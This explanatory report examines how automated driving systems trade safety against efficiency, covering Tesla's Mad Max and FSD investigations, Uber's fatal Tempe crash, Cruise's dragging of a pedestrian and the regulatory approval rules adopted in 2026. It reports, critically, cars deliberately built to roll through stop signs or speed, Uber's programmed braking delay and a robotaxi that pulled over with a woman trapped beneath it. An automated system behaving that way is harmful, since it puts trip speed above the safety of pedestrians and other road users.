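NHTSA did not order any change. On 24 October 2025 it said that it was asking Tesla for information about Mad Max, and added, in a statement carried by Claims Journal (2025), that responsibility for the driving, and for obeying traffic law, lies entirely with the human driver. Tesla later made a slower profile the default for new owners, and the manual now names Sloth as the default. But the car keeps whichever profile the driver last chose, so one tap is enough to make Mad Max permanent. (Tesla doesn't offer these profiles in Europe, where it has other speed functions.)

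### The investigation into red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened its investigation into traffic violations under Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 7 October 2025, before the Mad Max mode came back, so Jalopnik's headline has the order of events wrong. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody.

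The most common violations are entering a junction against a red light and driving against the direction of traffic. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars failing to stop, or to stay stopped, at red lights, as well as six reports of crashes, four of which caused injuries. In the second kind of violation, cars drive into an oncoming lane, cross a double yellow line or try to turn the wrong way into a road. A smaller number of reports describe cars going straight on from turn-only lanes, a fault that was also part of the 2023 recall.

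At least some of the cars in the red-light crashes seem to have stopped and then set off while the light was still red. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an account republished by the Chinese portal Sina in September, reports that investigators inferred the fault may lie in the software's decisions and not in its cameras. NHTSA's opening notice does not draw that conclusion. Some complainants told the agency that the car's display had shown the wrong colour, which suggests that the car misperceived the light. Several incidents also happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. If the software generally put too little weight on red lights, the violations should be more spread out, so the cluster suggests that something about that junction confused it. Putting efficiency first also doesn't easily explain driving into an oncoming lane, which doesn't usually save time.

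NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, required Tesla to reconstruct every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include what the software took the signal to be, whether that was accurate and what the software planned to do next. These data could show whether the fault was in the car's planning, because it registered a red light and still planned to go, or in its perception, because it registered green. NHTSA also asked whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. This is its main concern, because drivers using driver assistance have to prevent violations and need some warning to do so. They get very little when a car waits properly at a red light and then starts to move.

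By the time of the letter, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the manufacturer and 4 media reports, 80 in all, some of which may describe the same event. Sina reports that Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 after saying it had to review about 8,313 records by hand. In early September 2026 the case was still a "preliminary evaluation", the first stage of a defect investigation, and had led to no recall. Sina gives the count as about 80, the same as the December total, so NHTSA may not have published a new one. News stories sometimes confuse this case with a different FSD investigation, into crashes in glare, fog and dust, which moved up a stage in March 2026, according to the electric-car site Electrek.

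The December letter's list of alleged defects covers red lights, wrong-way driving, misuse of lanes and railway crossings, but not speeding. NHTSA left open the option of considering other violations, but its formal investigation has so far concentrated on behaviour that might be error rather than behaviour that Tesla sells as a feature. The agency's reasoning is consistent, because a driver who selects Mad Max can expect the car to speed and can intervene, but would not expect a stationary car to run a red light.

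That reasoning fails if the driver isn't watching. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. The reasoning doesn't apply at all to Tesla's Robotaxis, which use an automated driving system (ADS). *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) records a petition from September 2026 alleging that the Robotaxis speed past schools when the lower limit is in force. The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. There are about 1,000 such cars, and the petition reports no crashes. If the allegation is true, Tesla can't blame a driver for not slowing down.

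### How a car learns to roll through a stop

Notebookcheck describes Tesla's Mad Max as an algorithm taught to behave more like human drivers in a hurry. If so, some of its behavior may come from imitation learning rather than from rules written by Tesla's engineers.

A model trained to imitate human drivers can learn to roll through stop signs. In an invented example, a developer has 100 recordings of drivers at all-way stops with nobody else around. Ten drivers halt and 90 roll through at 8 km/h. A simple imitation model outputs one speed, and training penalises it by the square of its difference from each recorded speed. The average, 7.2 km/h, has the lowest total penalty, so the model rolls through. A million recordings in the same proportions would produce the same result.

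More complex models learn a probability for each possible action. Such a model would learn a 90% chance of rolling and a 10% chance of stopping. If the car always takes the most likely action, it rolls every time and so breaks the rule more often than the people it learned from.

The model also learns when people roll through stop signs. Drivers tend to stop fully if another car is waiting, a pedestrian is near the kerb or they can't see round the corner. A model that learns these patterns ends up with conditions close to those in Tesla's rolling-stop feature, but there is no list for a regulator to read or setting for an engineer to switch off.

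Self-driving cars may learn to speed in much the same way. In recordings of a busy road, the speed of the car in front often predicts what the driver did next better than the posted limit does. Training therefore encourages the model to rely on the speed of traffic and may do little to make it use the limit. A further, so far hypothetical, risk is that cars which match the speed of traffic will eventually make up much of that traffic, and none of them would pull the average speed back towards the limit.

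Developers can correct for this by discarding the illegal recordings, but in the stop-sign example that removes nine-tenths of the data, including whatever else those drivers did well. They can instead count the legal recordings more heavily. With the model that learns probabilities, counting each full stop a little more than nine times makes stopping the most likely action. The model that learns an average would still roll through at 1 km/h even if each full stop were counted 63 times. Developers can also add a separate rule that overrides the model at stop signs and speed limits. That rule depends on the car reading the signs correctly, and in Brussels johanna.be found FSD displaying a limit of 50 km/h in many 30 km/h zones.

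This could plausibly have produced the driving that people have reported from Teslas, but it is hard to show that it did. Tesla could just as well have made its cars drive fast by setting a high maximum speed, and its own release notes suggest that it did at least that.

### Waymo's more assertive robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has also moved towards driving like a human, in cars run by an ADS with nobody at the wheel. Its early cars were famously timid, waiting a long time at junctions and letting other drivers cut in. In 2025 Waymo's managers told the Wall Street Journal and other news outlets that the company had deliberately made the cars more assertive. They argued that a hesitant car holds up traffic and confuses the people around it, and that a service can't grow in a city as busy as San Francisco if its cars wait for everybody.

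This argument has some merit. Drivers predict one another's moves from habit, so a car that stops where no human would may get hit from behind. A driver who edges forward at a four-way stop when it is his turn breaks no law and makes the junction easier for everyone.

The objection is that "assertive" driving can include accepting a smaller gap in oncoming traffic as well as taking one's turn. A smaller gap leaves less time to recover if the software has misjudged the other car's speed. A human who drives this way takes the risk for one car, whereas Waymo sets it for a whole fleet. Driving like local people also doesn't guarantee driving legally. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket, and federal investigators were soon looking into how the company's cars behaved around stopped school buses. Neither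 episode proves that assertiveness was the cause, since a car can also make an illegal turn because it misread a sign.

### Uber's delayed braking in Tempe

In the worst of these cases, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, which was still under development, and one employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

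| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took her for | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | An unknown, stationary object | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept going |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | A bicycle, stationary | Kept going |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Kept going |
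| 1.5 | 70 km/h | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The same | The operator took the wheel |

The modest drop in speed had nothing to do with the woman. The car was slowing for a right turn on its route.

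Most of the failures were in perception and prediction. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them and its training course included them.

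Uber deliberately built in the final one-second delay. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked if the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

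Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. Braking hard for hazards that aren't there is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the vehicles behind. Uber had some reason to worry about this. In the 18 months before the crash, it recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed needless braking. It accepted that a momentary delay might be reasonable in a developmental system, but objected to combining the delay with a design that kept the car from braking hard when a crash was unavoidable.

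A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows the effect of the one-second delay before braking. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. If it had braked immediately, under the limit then in force on jerk (how quickly braking can change), the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach full force, and the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and with that limit immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h. The original jerk limit, which kept the ride smooth, therefore mattered at least as much as the delay, which drew most of the attention.

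The Volvo had factory-installed forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its own system active, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed sensors that worked perfectly, so the true odds of avoiding her were worse, but a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle gave similar results.

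The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, for 5 seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and found that Uber's poor oversight had contributed. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it went down to one. It told investigators that it did this partly because it could then run more cars. This staffing decision, which involved no software, put output ahead of a safeguard more plainly than any other decision in the case.

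The car had passed no official test of its driving, because none existed. NHTSA had issued only voluntary guidance for automated driving systems. Arizona required companies testing with a person in the car to obey existing laws, but did not ask them for an application or evidence of safety. The state suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). It had removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's history when it changed the object's label, and could account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and had restored the second operator. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than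 4 seconds before the point of impact and avoided the pedestrian. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. Results from one familiar loop at 25 mph are weak evidence about a 45 mph road, but they suggest that the delay had brought little benefit.

### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco made a crash much worse by trying to clear the lane afterwards. Clearing the lane helps traffic and is usually safer too, since a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which was in the next lane (Carrier Management, 2024). The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, and was running on its ADS with nobody at the wheel. It hit her and stopped. It then classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with her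 trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), and she survived with severe injuries.

Cruise designed its cars to get out of traffic after some collisions and to stay put after others. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, identified three errors that led to the wrong response. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, the software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had had correct information, so the failure counts as incompetence under the test of whether better perception would have changed the outcome.

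But the design also reflects a judgement about what a car should do when it has just hit something and can't locate it. It can wait for a human to look or drive on to the kerb. Waiting blocks the lane, perhaps for half an hour if someone has to come out, while driving on is nearly always harmless. A designer who mostly wants to keep streets clear will let the car move unless it has evidence of a person nearby. One who mostly wants to avoid the rare disaster will keep it still unless it has evidence that nobody is there. Cruise later moved from the first policy towards the second. In November 2023 it recalled all 950 of its cars and updated the software so that they would stay stationary in similar cases, Fortune (2023) reported.

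Unlike Uber in Arizona, Cruise held permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had authorised it to run cars without a driver, and in August 2023 the state's utilities commission had cleared it to charge fares in San Francisco at any hour. Even so, one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian underneath it while pulling over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to the company's statement on TipRanks, one reason was the department's view that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

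Cruise's statements to officials became a separate scandal. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging but never mentioned it aloud, and the evidence did not establish that they meant to deceive. Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, thinks most of the journalists who covered it hadn't read it, so the common account that Cruise simply hid the video deserves some suspicion. Still, officials who missed that part of the video would have believed that the car hit the woman and stopped.

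### Which preferences are documented

The rolling stop is the only fully documented case. Tesla's own filing described software that recognised a stop sign and drove past it without halting. Tesla's American driving profiles are nearly as well documented. The company has stated that the more assertive profiles allow higher speeds and has given lateness as the reason for Mad Max, though the reported missed stop signs may be errors. A preference for efficiency is an inference in the red-light and wrong-lane cases that NHTSA is investigating, and the cluster at Joppa counts against it. The claim that any particular Tesla speeds because it learned to from human drivers is also an inference.

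Uber explained that it delayed braking to avoid needless hard manoeuvres, so its preference for smoothness is documented. Nothing suggests that its car was trying to save time. Cruise's errors are also documented, but its car's preference for clear lanes is inferred from what the car did by default. Waymo has said that it wants more assertive cars, but road measurements would be needed to show whether they accept more risk as a result.

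## What regulators examine before approval

When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, no official test of its driving existed. Regulators have since written several sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). The earliest international rules set speeds, distances and times that a tester can measure. Under the newest rules, the maker chooses most of the measurements and must persuade an authority that they show the car is safe enough.

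### A rule with numbers in it

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the system keeps the car in its lane and the human may stop watching until the system signals. The regulation comes from a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum where dozens of governments, many outside Europe, agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) allows these systems to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised it to 130 km/h.

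The regulation requires a minimum gap to the car in front of 1.2 seconds (6.7 metres) at 20 km/h and 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h. A planner that tailgates to save time breaks this rule, however much weight its designers gave to progress. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the automated car must restore it at the next opportunity, but without braking harshly unless there is an emergency.

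A separate criterion covers the cut-in itself. If the other car is slower and holds its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is taken when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane line. The formula describes a car that starts to brake 0.35 seconds later and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needs v²/12 metres to lose a speed difference of v, and dividing that distance by v gives a time of v/12 seconds.

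Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 20 km/h. The difference is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, so the threshold is 11.1/12 + 0.35, or about 1.28 seconds. At that closing speed, 1.28 seconds is a gap of about 14 metres. This criterion therefore requires the automated car to avoid a crash if the other driver leaves 15 metres, but not if he leaves 12.

An appendix to the regulation gives guidance on which crashes a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. The driver in its model takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that the other car is cutting in, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared. In the example above, this driver would need about 24 metres, measured from when the other car's drift becomes noticeable. The formula allows the automated car about 22 metres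 from the same point, including the 8 metres by which the gap shrinks during the 0.72 seconds in which the drift is visible. The requirement for the automated car is therefore slightly stricter than what the model driver could achieve.

Regulation 157's model of a careful driver describes how the driver reacts to a danger someone else created. It doesn't cover how fast the driver goes on a wet evening or how small a gap the driver will pull into, though a preference for efficiency would show in those decisions. The regulation also doesn't require the maker to disclose the planner's objective. These omissions matter less on a motorway than they would in a city, because under the original version the car never changes lanes and the regulation sets its following distance.

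### From the application file to the certificate

A driverless taxi in a city meets cyclists, double-parked vans, school crossings and temporary signs, and nobody has written a table of distances that covers them all. The EU's rules for such vehicles rely much more on documents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, as adopted in 2022, covered fully automated vehicles used within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or for automated parking. (Driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD is instead approved through UN Regulation 171 and an EU exemption for new technology.) UN Regulation 185, which governments adopted in June 2026 for automated driving systems generally, involves much the same steps. Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that will serve part of a European city.

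In the EU, the examination begins with an application file. The company describes the operating conditions, the sensors, the maps and the main functions, including planning. It also supplies a block diagram of the software, its acceptance criteria (the results it counts as good enough) and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The entries describing the system don't specifically cover the planner's objective or its weights, but one, for the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", is broad enough that an assessor could use it to request them. A company could also fill in that entry with a paragraph about its development process.

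The authority then audits the company's safety management system, the procedures for finding hazards, deciding how to address them and tracking them after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, explains that the UN rules require this system to cover the vehicle's whole life and to undergo periodic internal and external audits. An auditor can check, for example, who may change the planner's settings and who must approve those changes. Such checks are useful, but a company can follow an excellent procedure and still choose settings that make its cars drive aggressively.

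Regulators next examine the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. For example, a company might claim that its taxi overtakes cyclists safely because it pulls out only if it can leave 1.5 metres of clearance. Its evidence might be 50,000 simulated overtakes, 200 on a track and six months of supervised driving. An assessor can challenge any part of this, perhaps because the simulated cyclists never wobble or the clearance is too small on a hill. But the company can make the whole argument without stating how many seconds of delay its planner allows to avoid a riskier pass, so the assessor learns that figure only by thinking to ask for it.

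Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the company must also show that its simulator is credible. Under the UN rules, it has to document the software tools and their limitations, and the authority judges whether the results can support the claims based on them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that these requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff. MEMA (2026), the American suppliers' association, found that the draft did not set clear common criteria for accepting simulated results. Both complaints can be right, because the rules could control in detail how a company runs its simulator without specifying how good the simulator has to be.

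The authority, or a testing body it appoints, then moves on to track and road tests. It can repeat some of the company's tests, watch others and order new ones. It can stage the same event many times on a track, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, while it has little control over the ordinary traffic in a road test. The EU sorts test situations into nominal scenarios (ordinary driving), critical scenarios (rare emergencies) and failure scenarios (broken parts). A preference for efficiency over safety is more likely to show in nominal scenarios, such as when the car could slow down on an uneventful street but doesn't.

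If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type-approval certificate for that type of system. An identification number links the certificate to the relevant software, which matters when the maker later updates it.

### What counts as an unreasonable risk

The EU regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The comparison covers the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users together. A robotaxi never drives drunk or falls asleep, which lowers its overall risk a good deal. On a literal reading, it could therefore pass cyclists more closely than a careful driver would and still have a lower overall risk than a manually driven vehicle.

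The technical annexes give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptance criterion. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million km. This is much stricter than the indifference points in the research rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, though those covered all crashes, not just fatal ones. But the criterion limits only the total risk, so meeting it doesn't show whether the maker reduced the risk as far as it could or accepted some of it to make trips quicker, and no company will drive 300 million km before approval to find out.

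The definitions also don't clearly cover hazards that designers build in on purpose. They divide hazards into those caused by malfunctions and those caused by the system's shortcomings, conditions such as fog, or foreseeable human misuse. The European Commission defines a malfunction as a departure from what the designers intended, so Tesla's rolling stop wasn't one, because engineers had programmed it. Nor was it a missed detection, which is the regulation's example of a shortcoming. An assessor would probably have caught the rolling stop anyway, since a maker must show that its vehicle respects traffic rules, but would find it harder to object to a pass that was legal but needlessly close.

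### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted two versions of the same rules for automated driving systems (ADS). Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. The matching Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the global version (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, said in March that both texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026).

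Under the central standard, as summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The second requirement closes some of the gap in the EU's definition, because a careful driver doesn't treat safe driving at other times as a reason to pass cyclists too closely. How much it closes depends on who defines a careful driver. Under a proposal for official guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that level of safety, with allowance for national differences. The manufacturer would then draw up the benchmark, and the authority would decide whether to accept it. If the manufacturer based the benchmark on recordings of ordinary traffic, speeding could count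 as careful driving.

Under the January 2026 draft, an ADS "shall comply with traffic rules" in force where it operates, and its driving must not cause a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports both as design goals but objects to them as legal requirements in the United States. It argues that state and local traffic laws often call for judgement, and that no driving system can rule out every collision when sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The Alliance would rather judge both by the general test of unreasonable risk. That test would be easier to apply, but it would turn two absolute requirements into considerations that a manufacturer may weigh against others.

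The draft also requires an ADS to avoid unreasonable disruption to the flow of traffic, which is close to an efficiency requirement. Read broadly, this could push makers towards smaller gaps and quicker starts. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording to prevent that, under which an ADS would not breach the requirement by joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, even though these may make others adjust their speed. A robotaxi that waits for a comfortable gap would therefore comply, even with a queue behind it.

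As written, these provisions together put safety first, because they ban causing a collision outright but ban disruption only when it is unreasonable. They don't settle what the car should do when waiting would delay it by 20 seconds and going would carry a small risk. To decide that, an assessor has to ask what a careful driver would do.

The draft does put safety before efficiency in one situation: after a collision, the car must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise adopted a similar policy after its robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States, so a car that follows the rule could block a road for a good while, which the drafters evidently considered acceptable.

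Regulators have not fully decided whose safety counts. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals, proposed adding them to the definition of other road users. According to UNECE, some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the drafting group postponed the question to a July meeting. The rules already list animal behaviour among the situations relevant to driving.

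Regulation 185 should take effect at the end of January 2027. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement that they have six months to object. Only objections from more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, would stop it. The Global Technical Regulation has been on the UN's register since June, but it doesn't bind carmakers until a country writes it into its own law. China is preparing national rules with additional and more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a record of the January drafting session.

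Mutual recognition makes the first authority's work very important. Once one member of the 1958 agreement has approved a system, the maker can sell it in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). At the January session, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's expertise also apply to countries that receive an approved car. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. If that authority doesn't examine how the car trades off time against risk, the authorities in the receiving countries don't have to either.

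Official guidance might eventually include instructions for assessors to ask whether a self-driving car puts efficiency before safety. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) presents the regulatory text in a table alongside explanations and examples. Its topics include safety cases, simulation and confirmatory tests. It was still in draft in autumn 2026.

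### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Most of those standards were written when every car had a human driver, and MEMA notes that they deal with separate systems or components. None of them tests how an automated driving system drives, so a company can meet them all without showing any official how its car behaves at a junction.

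Tesla itself certifies the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit query about the car to review whether Tesla had met its legal duties. An audit query can lead to difficult questions and demands for documents, but it doesn't test how the car drives, and Tesla doesn't have to volunteer the objective its planning software optimizes.

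NHTSA can also act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, as it did with FSD Beta in 2023. In such cases it can demand internal data, as it did in its letter to Tesla about red lights. American regulators can examine the software in more depth than the European application form requires, but usually after something has gone wrong.

The new global rules probably won't change this soon. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of them, and may decline in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into federal law. One obstacle is that American safety standards must by law be objective, and nobody has yet found an objective test for driving like a competent and careful human. This requirement was meant to keep standards strict and clear, but it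 has so far helped to leave the country without a federal standard for automated driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. For deployment, the department's rules have long required the maker to certify that the car is designed to obey traffic law within its operating conditions, except where breaking a rule makes its occupants or other people safer. That wording doesn't allow a car to break the law to save time, and it addresses the trade-off between efficiency and safety more directly than most rules do. But the department works mainly from what companies submit, and it doesn't require them to disclose the weights the car's planning software gives to safety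 and efficiency.

### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation, in addition to type approval, before a car may drive itself on British roads. To qualify, the car must be able to travel safely and legally without a human monitoring or controlling it. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car may therefore qualify even if its maker expects it to break traffic law occasionally.

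Ministers must set out what is acceptable in a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires them to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The statement is a natural place for a government to say how much risk to a pedestrian, if any, is justified to save a minute of travel. The Act leaves that choice to ministers. They planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

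The Act itself does not require a company to disclose its planner's objective. However, the company behind an authorised car commits a crime if it gives false information relevant to safety, or withholds such information when the authorities have required it. An inspector who asks the right question can therefore expect an honest answer.

### Why regulators leave the design to the maker

Regulators have avoided requiring every planner to use an approved set of weights, or anything similar. The new UN rules are meant to be "technology neutral": they state what a car must achieve and leave the method to its maker. One practical reason is that a rule about weights would not cover end-to-end systems that have no such weights.

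Industry adds that detailed rules become outdated. MEMA warns that they could lock in early technical assumptions and discourage other designs. The AAMVA (2026), whose members run US states' licensing and registration offices, also favours performance-based requirements. UNECE has a diplomatic reason to avoid detailed rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that it wants to spare manufacturers a patchwork of national rules. Governments that certify cars in such different ways could hardly have agreed on one design. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN group behind the rules, told AFP that they are "not a compromise on safety".

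The most common objection to using a careful human driver as the benchmark is that it is too vague, and groups that otherwise disagree share this objection. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, says the general idea is sound but insufficient, because without objective criteria neither the maker nor the regulator can tell whether a car meets it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes nearly the same complaint, but the two want different remedies. Carmakers want measurable targets in a system where they certify their own cars. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check each safety case, which might otherwise become the company's unreviewed statement about its own product. In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 68% of American adults thought safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones.

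Consumer Reports has the stronger case on independent checking. A company makes its own safety case and profits if it is accepted, and it has especially little reason to bring up how heavily its software weights making progress on the road. It is less certain that outsiders could do the checking well. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that third-party testers have the technical capacity to assess an automated driving system across the full range of complex situations. Carmakers have an interest in raising this doubt, but it may still be correct, since the people who best understand these systems mostly work for the companies that build them.

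Regulators don't examine how a car trades safety against efficiency, though they could do so and remain technology-neutral. Makers can measure this trade-off in simulation, and an authority could require every applicant to report the result for the same overtaking manoeuvre. The requirement would work for both hand-written planners and end-to-end systems without dictating their design. Companies would probably want to keep the results confidential, and they could reasonably object that one manoeuvre proves little about others. The results would also be only as reliable as the simulator.

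## What a passed test or simulation can show

The most direct way to show that a self-driving car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. The method is sound, but it takes far longer than any approval process.

### How far a car must drive without a death

In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least that safe. Suppose the fleet is really no safer than human drivers, so that r, its deaths per mile, is 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is very nearly e^(−rn). A clean record is convincing only if luck would rarely produce it, and 95% confidence means setting that chance at 5%:

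e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles (443 million km)

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

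All this driving would show only that the fleet is no worse than average. To show that it is 20% better, the same hundred cars would have to drive over 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The mileage figure comes from Kalra and Paddock, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. The EU's example criterion of one death per 10 million hours is also hard to check, because it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 900 million km at 30 km/h. If the maker updates the software halfway through, somebody has to decide whether the earlier miles still count.

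Li and colleagues also object to treating all miles alike. A car can follow another down a motorway for hours without facing a difficult decision. They would rather count the conflicts a car met and record how each one ended.

By the same arithmetic, common events take far fewer miles to measure. Human drivers in Michigan have about three recorded crashes per million miles, so one million miles without a crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well. Habits take even less driving to measure. A tester can measure how closely a car follows other traffic in an afternoon, because the car does it whenever it drives in traffic. No test before approval can cover enough miles to establish a death rate, but that doesn't justify leaving the car's habits unmeasured.

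### Why a risky habit survives a short list of scenarios

Suppose a car follows one second behind other traffic when two seconds would be safer, and that this adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash each time the car in front brakes sharply. A track test with 50 braking runs would miss the problem 99.95% of the time. Testers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one extra crash. On the road, a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each encountering sharp braking 20 times a day, would have an extra crash every five days on average.

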